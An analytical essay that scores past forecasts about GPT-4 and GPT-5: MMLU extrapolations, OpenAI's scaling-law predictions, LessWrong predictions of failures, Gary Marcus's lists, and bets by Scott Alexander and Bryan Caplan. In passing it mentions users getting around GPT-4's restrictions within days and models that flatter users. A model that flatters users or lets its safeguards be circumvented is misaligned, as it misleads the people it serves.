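A reader objected to this way of judging the forecast. McAleese had in effect predicted that GPT-4 would get 20.6% of the questions wrong, and it got 13.6% wrong, so the forecast implied about 50% more mistakes than GPT-4 made.

McAleese replied that percentage error is the right measure of how far a result falls from a fitted line. GPT-3 had scored only 43.9%, and nobody could have known beforehand that GPT-4 would come so close to 100%. Another reader gave the example of a 91% forecast and a 99% result, where the error rate is a ninth of the one predicted. McAleese answered that two students with those marks would both get an A. The reader then used the example of aviation, where a 99% rate of safe flights would mean dozens of crashes an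 hour and a 99.99999% rate would mean about one a year.

The critics' arithmetic is correct. The same forecast has an error of 8% if the grader counts right answers and 51% if the grader counts wrong ones, so the percentage alone can't show whether the forecast was good. One reader recommended comparing odds instead. McAleese's forecast implied 3.9 right answers for every wrong one, and GPT-4 gave 6.4. The forecast was off by a factor of 1.65, whether the grader counts right or wrong answers.

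McAleese's point about GPT-3 also has some merit, since a forecast should get credit for the amount of improvement it predicted. But that amount depends on the baseline the grader uses. In February 2023 the best published MMLU score was still Flan-PaLM's 75.2%.

| Starting point | Starting score | Forecast gain | Actual gain | Share of the gain foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | 35.5 points | 42.5 points | 84% |
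| Best published score in February 2023 | 75.2% | 4.2 points | 11.2 points | 38% |

The second row is the fairer test, because anyone could have looked up the 75.2%. McAleese did better than a forecast of no change, but missed most of the improvement. Still, a seven-point error isn't surprising for this method, since the fitted line is almost nine points off for GPT-3, one of the five models McAleese used to draw it. The post gave no range around the 79.4%, so readers can't tell whether McAleese expected errors of this size.

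### Text only, and other details

McAleese's clearest mistake was predicting that GPT-4 would handle only text, when it also accepted images. The prediction relied on a remark that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made at a question-and-answer session. Before the release, a commenter pointed out that this remark was very old and that Microsoft's German branch had just announced a model that could handle more than text. Forecasts based on a developer's statements can be wrong because the developer's plans have since changed.

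McAleese did better on the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The forecast of 8,192 tokens was right for one version of GPT-4. The other version could take 32,768, a figure a reader had already mentioned as a rumor. McAleese also expected a release around the middle of 2023, because Metaculus gave a 50% chance of one by May.

The retrospective counts the forecast of GPT-4's loss as a success, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it. OpenAI published GPT-4's loss only on its own computer code, while DeepMind's formula predicts loss on a different kind of text. McAleese estimated the true loss as 1.85 from GPT-4's MMLU score, using the fitted line between loss and MMLU score. That estimate can't confirm the forecast, because the forecast used the same line.

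McAleese also expected that people would do no better than chance at telling GPT-4's writing from a human's. There had been no formal test of this by the time of the retrospective. The closest later test is *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), in which people held conversations and judged whether the other party was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human at a rate not significantly different from 50%, which fits the forecast. However, they judged real humans to be human more often, and the rates for GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly. The experiment also tested conversation, while McAleese had extrapolated from tests of written articles.

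### What OpenAI could predict from its own small models

OpenAI didn't have to guess how many chips it was using. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how its researchers trained a series of much smaller models by the same methods and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the computing power and a, b and c are numbers chosen to match the small models. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as computing power grows, and c is the loss that remains. The researchers made their forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results from it. The models behind the curve had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, even the largest needed less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 had needed. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code with high accuracy.

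Loss on a company's private code means little to anyone else, so the researchers also tried to predict results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The researchers found that the average of −ln(pass rate) over a set of problems falls along a similar curve,

average of −ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where α and k are again numbers fitted to smaller models. Taking logarithms makes slow progress on hard problems visible. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a value of 2.3, and halving that value takes the pass rate to 32%.

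The researchers based this forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The technical report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

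These forecasts are impressive, but they weren't public before GPT-4's release. OpenAI recorded them before training finished and published them with the results in March 2023, so readers can't tell whether it made other forecasts that failed. To estimate pass rates, the researchers needed problems that every small model solved at least once in many tries, which made the task easier. The method therefore can't predict abilities that small models lack entirely. OpenAI did not publish a forecast for the whole of HumanEval, on which GPT-4 scored 67.0% and GPT-3.5 48.1%.

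GPT-4's result on a task called Hindsight Neglect went against an earlier trend. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In it, a model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, based on the odds and not on what happened afterward. For example, if a bet has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, taking it is a mistake even for someone who wins.

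*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the examples in the prompt are deliberately misleading. In all of them the good bets win and the bad bets lose, so a model could get every example right by looking only at the outcome. The model is then asked about a bet where the odds and the outcome point to different answers. Larger models had been wrongly relying on the outcome more often, and anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do very badly. OpenAI found instead that GPT-4 reversed the trend. The company acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict" and noted that others had recently seen a similar reversal.

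### Why a loss forecast does not predict particular skills

A model's loss is an average over a large amount of text, and any one skill affects only a small part of that text. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in arithmetic, because very few words in ordinary text depend on getting a sum right. OpenAI's own exam results show that a general improvement can help some skills much more than others.

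| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | about 10th percentile | about 90th percentile |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |
| GRE Writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

A forecaster who knew GPT-4's exact loss in advance still could not have known that the model would improve sharply on the bar exam but not in English literature.

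Scoring only the final answer adds to the problem, because it can make gradual progress look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose an answer takes 20 steps and any mistake makes it wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will reach the correct answer only 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it will succeed 67% of the time.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities that models give to the wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). For example, a small model might give the correct option 40% and each of three wrong options 20%, so it answers correctly. A larger model might give the correct option 45% but one wrong option 50%, so it answers incorrectly. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer (0.80 against 0.92), but it scores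 zero where the small model scores one. To forecast the score, a researcher would also need to know how the probability of each wrong option changes.

Across MMLU's many subjects, many of these ups and downs cancel out, which helps explain why McAleese's simple line worked as well as it did. The AI researcher Sam Bowman made a similar distinction in April 2023, writing that scaling laws precisely predict "some coarse-but-useful measures" of how capable future models will be (quoted in Willison, 2023). These predictions were enough to convince companies to pay for very expensive training runs, but companies could not use them to work out which tasks the finished model would be good at.

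The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist refused to give detailed forecasts for this reason. In *gpt-4 prediction*, written before the release, nostalgebraist argued that nobody could predict specific abilities in a way that was "more than trivially informed", and called the activity a form of gambling at best. (The post's main prediction, that GPT-4 wouldn't be very useful, is a claim about use rather than ability.)

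### What LessWrong users thought GPT-4 would fail at

In August 2022, a LessWrong user started the thread *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do*, asking for the easiest task that GPT-4 would still fail. Dozens of people replied, and many gave probabilities. Eight of their predictions are below. A prediction counts as scored only if someone has published a relevant test.

| GPT-4 would be unable to... | Confidence | Verdict |
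|---|---|---|
| Play an unfamiliar board game, about as complex as chess, as well as an average beginner | 90% | Probably right |
| Play a game like Battleship consistently well | over 75% | Right |
| Play a game like Battleship without illegal or useless moves | over 50% | Right |
| Recognize a figure, letter or number drawn with text characters | 85% | Depends on the drawing |
| Reverse a short string of English text | 65% | Unscored |
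| Give today's date | 90%, later 80% | Unscored |
| Reliably count how often a word occurs in a sentence, except perhaps for single-digit counts | over 60% | Unscored |
| Offer, in ten tries, one idea for improving itself that an AI researcher would think might work | 95% | Unscored |

*GameBench* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on board games. It tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on nine games for which the team knew of no published strategy guides. When GPT-4 simply chose its moves, it did worse than random play, mostly because it lost every match of one game. It did better when prompted to reason step by step, but the ratings still imply that a human would beat it about 83% of the time. However, very few matches involved humans, and GPT-4 already knew the rules of these games. The original prediction was about a game it had never seen, which should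 have been harder still, so the prediction was probably right.

Battleship gave a clearer result. *Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay* (Carvalho, Knap and Pollice, 2024) reports games between the same version of GPT-4 and an opponent that made random moves. GPT-4 lost between 96% and 100% of them, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in its answers. It also often broke the rules, so the prediction about illegal moves held up as well. Because the same person made both Battleship predictions and the same experiment tested them, they are closer to one success than to two.

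Carvalho and colleagues also tested pictures made of characters. GPT-4 recognized 84% to 92% of simple shapes drawn with ones in a grid of zeros, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. But it identified only 1% to 6% of molecules drawn with text characters. The person who made the prediction tried some other drawings after the release and put GPT-4's success rate very roughly at 20%, better than expected. The prediction didn't specify how complex the drawings could be or how often GPT-4 had to succeed.

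If the drawing prediction counts as right, the thread's four scored entries have an average Brier score of 0.09, which is very good. If it counts as wrong, the average is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time.

For the other four, the only evidence is what readers tried for themselves.

- **Reversing strings.** A few days before the release, the predictor explained that GPT-4 would probably fail at 100 characters but might manage 50. Readers then tried sentences on GPT-4 and on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of it. Most attempts worked, though one contained two mistakes. The predictor conceded and called it a miss.
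- **Today's date.** A model has no clock, so this looked safe. But OpenAI began to include the date in the hidden text that ChatGPT receives before a user's first message, and the predictor admitted being wrong. Another user had warned back in August 2022 that OpenAI might let the model look the date up, which is why the predictor had dropped from 90% to 80%.
- **Counting words.** A reader reported that GPT-4 had correctly counted the word "all" in a sentence. The word occurred five times, and the prediction had made an exception for single digits, so this success doesn't count against it.
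- **Helping to improve AI.** Nobody seems to have tried the experiment, which would need a researcher to judge sets of ten suggestions. One reply called the prediction overconfident because it said that every suggestion would be bad.

The date prediction failed because OpenAI changed the product, not the model. Several other people in the thread tried to avoid this problem by adding conditions to their predictions, such as GPT-4 having no access to outside tools. Predictions without such a condition depended partly on what OpenAI's product team decided to build.

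The way people ask also affects the result. One user predicted, without giving a probability, that GPT-4 would fail to multiply five-digit numbers. A reader asked it for 12,345 × 13,579 and got a wrong answer. Another reader split the work over three prompts, told GPT-4 to check each step, and got the correct answer, 167,632,755. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something. Several of the published tests used only one or two ways of asking, which makes it easier for a prediction of failure to look right at first and wrong later.

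The thread is a poor guide to what LessWrong users expected of GPT-4 overall, since its question was only about failures. (Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent skeptic, published a separate list of expected failures.) The question in a companion thread from 26 August 2022, *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?*, was about achievements with about a 5% chance. One user suggested a grandmaster rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, but OpenAI measured GPT-4's rating at 392, below the 5th percentile of competitors. Another suggested that GPT-4 might be the best translator for every language. OpenAI tested it on MMLU questions in 26 languages, but that test doesn't measure translation. Neither the translation suggestion nor a suggestion that GPT-4 could tutor students in most undergraduate subjects has a clear result.

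## How have the skeptics' predictions fared?

Few skeptics publish dated lists of what the next model will fail to do. Gary Marcus does it regularly, so many of the skeptics' checkable predictions are his. He posted *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* on 25 December 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released the model.

Marcus guaranteed that "minds will be blown" by GPT-4, and several people he knew had already tried it and been impressed. But he had heard that its design was essentially the same as GPT-3's, and he argued that such models have no internal picture of how the world works. He expected a bigger model to be better at faking a term paper, but thought people would eventually notice the gaps.

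In 2025 Marcus republished the essay as *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*, admitting that he had searched for "GPT-4" and replaced it. The new version describes the launch as still to come. He wrote it no later than 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5, because a blog's repost is dated that day. He also trimmed some lines, including a prediction that GPT-4 would not give reliable medical advice.

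| Marcus's prediction | GPT-4 in 2023 | GPT-5 in 2025 | Language models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silly errors that are hard to foresee | Right | Right | Still true, but vague |
| Unreliable reasoning | Right | Partly right | Wrong for mathematics |
| Common hallucinations | Right | Partly right | Not solved |
| Output too unpredictable to connect to other software | Mostly right | Increasingly wrong for coding, mostly right elsewhere | Wrong for coding |
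| No general intelligence | Right | Right | Right so far |
| Alignment unsolved | Right | Right | Right |
| Scaling alone is not enough | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Depends on the definition |

The first six predictions, which were about GPT-4, held up very well. The argument behind them applies to every model built the same way, and its record across those models is much more mixed.

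### What GPT-4 got wrong

GPT-4 made silly mistakes that were hard to foresee, as Marcus had predicted. It scored well on the bar exam but lost almost every game of Battleship to an opponent making random moves. GPT-5 was uneven too, even on METR tasks of similar length. But Marcus never said how many errors would count as "a significant number", and hardly anyone expected a model without any, so it is hard to think of a plausible GPT-4 that would have proved him wrong.

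GPT-4's reasoning was also patchy, as its exam results showed. But as a claim about the whole approach, the prediction has failed in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede list the results of 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*: in May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years; OpenAI released a proof of the Navier-Stokes problem in September and hundreds of other solutions in October; and on 20 November, Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics.

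Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Riemann proof comes with 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. "Stochastic parrots" is a dismissive name for language models from 2021, which Aaronson uses jokingly. Someone had asked Aaronson at dinner the night before whether such a proof was still several years away.

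Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objects that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, guided the AI for months. That is a good reason not to call it general intelligence, but a much weaker defense of the prediction that models would get tripped up in longer and more complex reasoning. A better defense is that Lean rejects every faulty step, so a model can make many mistakes on the way to a correct proof. The proof shows that AI can find the right steps, but it doesn't show that AI's reasoning can be trusted when nothing is checking it.

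Hallucination, in which a model fluently states things that aren't true, remained common in GPT-4. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less often but still did so. Marcus had also warned of escalating misinformation. Around New Year 2025, in *Review of past predictions*, he judged that AI-generated misinformation had spread as he expected but had done less damage than he feared.

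Marcus was right that GPT-4 by itself would not be a general intelligence able to drive a car or run a household robot, though very few people had claimed it would be. He was also right about alignment, the match between what people want from a model and what it does. Users found ways around GPT-4's restrictions within days. In October 2026, *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (Marcus, 2026) listed deepfake pornography, phishing, disinformation and a wave of hacks among the technology's harms. Most of these involve people misusing AI, so they are stronger evidence of weak safeguards than of what models do unprompted.

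### Can other software rely on a model's output?

Marcus's fourth and riskiest prediction was that developers would not be able to reliably connect GPT-4's text to other programs, such as a database or a virtual assistant, and get predictable results.

Coding agents now depend on a language model's ability to write instructions that an ordinary program can read. The model writes an instruction to open a file, change a line or run a test. The program carries it out and sends back the result, and the model writes its next instruction based on that result. If the program often couldn't read the instructions, the agent would be useless.

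Marcus was mostly right about GPT-4. In June 2023 OpenAI added a way for GPT-4 to request actions from other software in a set format. In OpenAI's later tests, that version followed complicated formats less than 40% of the time. In August 2024 the company reported 100% for a newer model, which it had trained on such formats and run with software that blocked any token that would break the required format. Blocking those tokens guarantees that another program can read the model's request, but the requested action may still be a bad idea.

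In the GPT-5 version, Marcus extended the prediction to agents, and outside programming it mostly held up in 2025. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes one case in which OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

In programming, the prediction was failing within months. In *November Inflection*, Fowler dates the change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and credits the model together with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Fowler quotes Adam Tornhill, who has programmed for almost four decades, wrote his last line of code by hand in late 2025 and has directed agents since. By February 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer was describing agents that wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the finished application, tested it and kept correcting it. According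 to Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (2026), Marcus called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype" because Shumer had no data showing that AI could write complex applications without errors.

But an agent that makes mistakes can still be useful if it can catch them. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete a 100-step job correctly only 37% of the time. If tests let it find and fix nine mistakes out of ten, that rises to about 90%. Programmers have such tests, but there are generally none for booking a hotel or sorting out an insurance claim. This probably explains much of the gap between Tornhill's experience and the drop-down menu. It also means that Marcus was partly right about the models but wrong about what developers could build with them.

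### Has scaling alone run out?

The seventh prediction was that larger models would be useful only up to a point. Within a decade, "maybe much less", the field would shift from pure scaling to combining language models with other techniques, and trustworthy AI would need new designs with explicit knowledge and models of the world at their core. A decade from the original essay ends in December 2032. (The reissue moves that deadline to 2035, though it leaves in place a forecast of what historians will write in 2043.)

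Marcus listed this prediction as pending at the start of 2025 and declared a large part of it fulfilled in April 2026. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gives that title to Claude Code, whose source code had leaked. At its center he found a 3,167-line file of conventional code with 486 branch points, where fixed rules determine what the program does next. He calls this neurosymbolic AI, a combination of neural networks with explicit rules, which he has recommended for 25 years. He thinks Claude Code is better because of these rules, not scaling.

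Marcus has a point, since companies have improved their products in many ways besides making models larger. But he defines "neurosymbolic" very broadly. One of his readers noted that OpenAI was already filtering GPT-3's text with simple rules. If rules wrapped around a language model are enough, the field had made the shift before Marcus predicted it. He had also forecast new designs with world models "at their very core", and the core of Claude Code is still a language model. Anthropic had been selling Claude Code for months before November 2025, and the change that month was in the model. Marcus accepts that the rest of his program, including world models, is still to come.

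His fourth and seventh predictions are also in tension. If Claude Code confirms the seventh, it is also the best evidence against the fourth, because it is a language model whose output other software reads and acts on thousands of times a day.

### Seven out of seven for 2024?

On 10 March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year. In his New Year review he called all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for o3, which OpenAI had announced in December but not released. He then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, for a critique.

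Habryka wrote an opposite for each prediction and asked which version fitted 2024 better. For example, the opposite of "7-10 GPT-4 level models" is fewer than seven or more than ten. The method is useful for vague predictions because the grader has to say what would have counted as a failure.

| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were more than 20, from over ten companies |
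| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models such as o3, which work through a problem at length before answering |
| Price wars | 1 | Strong price competition, though the best models stayed expensive |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over competitors) | 0.8 | Unclear, but leaning Marcus's way |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly correct |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Among the fastest adoptions of any technology in US history |
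| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia and other suppliers made enormous profits |
| **Total** | **3.25 out of 7** | |

Marcus replied that this was uncharitable. He said that there were very few models when he predicted seven to ten, and that people were surprised he expected so many. He also argued that Habryka had invented his own definition of profits, and that companies had run trial projects with AI without necessarily adopting it. He was most annoyed at getting no credit for his GPT-5 prediction, because he said practically everybody had thought GPT-5 was imminent.

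Prediction markets support him on that last point. In January 2024 one gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would arrive before 2025, and in May the median forecast was still December. A bet against a 2024 release at those prices would have returned between two and four times the stake. But Marcus's main claim was "no massive advance", and he mentioned GPT-5 only in parentheses. If OpenAI had called o3 "GPT-5", the same events would have looked much worse for him. A commenter suggested that he should have predicted that larger training runs would bring no advance as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which would have been clearly correct.

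Habryka's test has a flaw too. As the opposite of "modest adoption", Habryka chose adoption either very close to zero or among the fastest in US history, rather than simply adoption that isn't modest. A wide range between those extremes fits neither description. And nobody could have known by the end of 2024 whether that year's adoption would last.

Giving Marcus half credit on GPT-5, adoption and profits raises his total to 4.65. Habryka thought a total of four, or at a stretch five, could be defended. A total of seven can't be, because Marcus's prediction of "7-10" was too low, though "at least seven" would have been correct.

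Marcus does concede other errors. He was "flat out wrong about investors": he doubted that OpenAI would manage another big funding round, but it then raised money at a valuation of over $150 billion. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, November 2026), he still counted his predictions of thin moats and price wars as successes but admitted that inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

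### Scott Alexander's bet on size

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2022 that larger models would fix the failures Marcus kept finding. For his post *My Bet*, he tested a newer version of GPT-3 on 15 prompts that Marcus had used to expose failures in GPT-2 and GPT-3. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold has absentmindedly poured a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. The original GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. The newer version had the person take a sip to see whether the grape juice had ruined the taste.

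| Prompts | Newer GPT-3, graded by Alexander | GPT-4, graded by a LessWrong user |
|---|---|---|
| 9 that GPT-2 had failed | 5 to 7 | 9 |
| 6 that GPT-3 had failed | 4.5 | 6 |

After GPT-4's release, other LessWrong users objected that Marcus's prompts were famous by then and almost certainly in its training data. The person who ran the test replied that they had reworded a couple of the prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well on those. Someone else noted that the blog posts containing the prompts mostly gave GPT-3's wrong answers, which wouldn't obviously teach a model the right ones. Neither reply settles the matter, since a couple of rewordings is a very small test.

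Another weakness is that Marcus had published these prompts because a model failed them. Models answer differently from one attempt to the next, so the old models would probably have passed a few on a second try. A fair comparison would have included rerunning the old models. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain 15 out of 15.

Marcus offered Alexander a different bet, that he and his co-author Ernest Davis, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find "lots of examples" of failed physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander turned it down because he also expected them to find such mistakes. Their agreement is further evidence that several of Marcus's seven predictions were safe ones.

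Marcus and Alexander disagreed about what the mistakes meant. Marcus thought they showed that language models lacked a model of the world, which people have. Alexander thought that people might build such models gradually out of simpler pattern matching, though he put his confidence in this theory at close to 50-50. He tried some of Marcus's questions on a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child lacked a world model too.

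Marcus's defenders on LessWrong said his claim was about kinds of problems, such as physical or social reasoning, not individual prompts. A critic answered that, if so, someone should be able to build a benchmark of such problems that models fail year after year. Such a benchmark would be a good test, much better than either side's examples.

Unlike Marcus, Alexander attached probabilities. Astral Codex Ten gives five forecasts:

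| Forecast | Probability | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, a language model that Marcus admits is significantly better than those of 2022 | 97% | Correct |
| By 2030, a language model that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, for example beating a ten-year-old | 66% | Open |
| The first general intelligence will descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
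| The same, without a shift to the neurosymbolic systems that Marcus favors | 66% | Open |
| The same, without any major shift in method at all | 40% | Open |

Only one has resolved, and with a stated probability of 97%, it was nearly as safe as Marcus's predictions. The fourth could turn into a dispute over what counts as "neurosymbolic". If the first general intelligence is a language model inside something like Claude Code, Marcus will call it neurosymbolic and Alexander probably won't.

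### An economist's exams

Bryan Caplan, an economics professor at George Mason University, made a skeptical forecast with much clearer terms. ChatGPT had scored 31 out of 100, a D, on his labor economics midterm. In January 2023 he bet Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, that AI would not be earning As by 2029.

Under the terms in *AI Bet!*, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice by 30 January 2029, allow one attempt at each, and grade the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five, and otherwise Caplan does. Since Caplan is grading his own bet, Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

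Caplan based his prediction on his estimate that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. The excitement about AI looked to him like mass hysteria. A reader replied that anyone who doubts every new technology will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every one that changes the world.

Caplan had expected a C in 2023, a B in three years and an even chance of an A by 2029. Within three months he had to revise his view, writing that "base rates have clearly failed me." He gave GPT-4 a score of 73 out of 100 on the same exam in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, where an A started at 60 and only three students had done better. Barnett had graded GPT-4's answers independently in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and also given it an A.

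Caplan first suspected that his blog post about the exam, which included model answers, was in the training data. So he tested GPT-4 on a midterm from a new course with no earlier exams. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan, 2023) reported on 3 April that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class.

GPT-4 did very differently that month on questions from another economist's recent finals, scoring four points out of 90, as Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester reports of his own exams in *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. ChatGPT had scored zero. Either Landsburg's questions needed a kind of reasoning that Caplan's didn't, or the two professors grade very differently. Either result alone would have given a misleading idea of how well GPT-4 understood economics.

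Caplan has not conceded, and the bet has more than two years to run. After the first A, he put his chance of winning at 10% to 15%. He had originally expected an AI in 2029 to have an even chance of an A on each exam, which would give it only an 11% chance of getting at least five out of six. For Barnett to have an 85% to 90% chance of winning, the AI needs about a 90% chance on each exam. (These figures treat the exams as independent, although one AI will sit all six.) So a single graded exam lowered Caplan's chance of winning from the 89% implied by his original expectation to 15% at most, which suggests that his base rate was never strong evidence about this technology.

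### Right about reliability, wrong about speed?

The skeptics can be defended as right that AI would stay unreliable, but some were wrong about more than how fast it would improve. Caplan did misjudge the speed, and GPT-4 beat his schedule by years. Marcus was less wrong about speed, since he expected both GPT-4 and GPT-5 to be far better than the models before them. His larger mistakes were about what people could eventually do with language models, such as proving theorems or running other software.

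The first half is true in one sense. Marcus wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that GPT-5 was underwhelming and hadn't solved hallucinations, and Newport's *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* was also lukewarm about the model. Companies that can't check an AI's work have good reason to care more about hallucinations than about mathematical ability.

But a gain in capability is also a gain in reliability, as METR's time-horizon formula shows. Suppose a task takes a skilled person an hour and β, the steepness of the curve, is 0.6. A model with a time horizon of five minutes completes the task 18% of the time, while a model with a horizon of 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, completes it 82% of the time. On that task, "more reliable" and "more capable" describe the same improvement. Yet the newer model still fails half the time on 12-hour tasks. A skeptic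 who tests each new model on tasks at the limit of its ability will therefore always find it unreliable, however much it improves on easier tasks.

The complaint about reliability has merit, because an 18% failure rate on an hour's work is still too high for many jobs. But scoring a prediction about reliability requires a fixed task and a numerical threshold, and Marcus's lists for GPT-4 and GPT-5 had neither.

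Some critics now argue about what should count as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and that the AI "proofs" of 2026 give people no insight, but they don't predict that AI will fail at mathematics. Marcus makes a similar complaint about the 250,000-page Riemann proof. Forecasters could put a date and a probability on whether later mathematicians will extract useful ideas from it, but not on whether it deserves to be called a proof without such ideas.

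## Were expectations for GPT-5 too high?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. It did about as well on METR's software tasks as forecasters had predicted by extending a trend line. Many users and commentators still called it a letdown. They had listened to what Sam Altman said about it and compared it with models they already had.

### What Altman promised

Altman had been praising GPT-5 since 2024, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman is afraid of OpenAI's GPT-5 creation*. *GPT 5*, an online collection of news about the model, records two very different statements he made about it in February 2025. In Tokyo he said, in translation, that GPT-5 and GPT-6 "will be like discovering new science". Ten days later he wrote that GPT-5 would be a system combining much of OpenAI's existing technology, including o3.

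The second statement was an accurate prediction. GPT-5 consists of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that selects which model answers.

By July 2025 Altman was promoting the model again. NDTV reported that he said on a podcast that GPT-5 had answered an emailed question he couldn't, which made him feel "useless", and that he compared the moment to the Manhattan Project. TechRadar's *OpenAI's CEO says he's scared of GPT-5* found these remarks more likely to cause skepticism than alarm. Just before the launch, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*, which got almost six million views. At the launch, he compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o to perhaps a college student, and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", as quoted in Marcus's *GPT-5*.

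OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) promised "a significant leap in intelligence". It listed gains in areas such as coding, writing and health, but no scientific discoveries of the kind Altman had suggested in Tokyo. Its more useful evidence was an internal test covering over 40 occupations, in which GPT-5 did as well as experts or better in roughly half the cases. An expert would match or beat an equally good expert at least half the time, so GPT-5 was near expert level or slightly below it on these tasks. The claim of expertise "in anything" was an exaggeration. Within hours users were posting GPT-5's silly mistakes, and Marcus soon had examples of it breaking the rules of chess.

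### What users complained about

Many complaints about GPT-5 had little to do with its ability. OpenAI made it the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, o3 and several other models. Users found GPT-5 colder, and more than 4,000 of them signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, Newport reports. OpenAI restored GPT-4o. Altman conceded that the company had handled the release badly (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

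OpenAI had made part of this change on purpose by training GPT-5 to flatter people less. On prompts designed to draw out flattery, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI's announcement noted that such a change can make users less satisfied. A forecast of GPT-5's abilities, even a perfect one, would not have covered this reaction.

Other users disliked the router. When it picked the fast model for a hard question, they got a much weaker answer than the reasoning model would have given. Free users also had to wait a few days for full access to reasoning.

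Traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, were disappointed too. The chance they gave OpenAI of having the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. They were betting only on which company would be ahead, but because they had money at stake, their reaction is better evidence than angry posts.

It is hard to know how many ordinary users felt let down. Wildeford, in an essay also titled *GPT-5*, puts ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week, so about one user in 175,000 signed the petition. About 98% of users paid nothing, and Wildeford thought GPT-5 was the best ChatGPT yet for them. The best evidence of disappointment comes from enthusiasts and commentators, who had also followed Altman most closely.

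### How close the forecasts were

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made the clearest forecast before the release. His median estimate for GPT-5's 50% time horizon was 2.75 hours.

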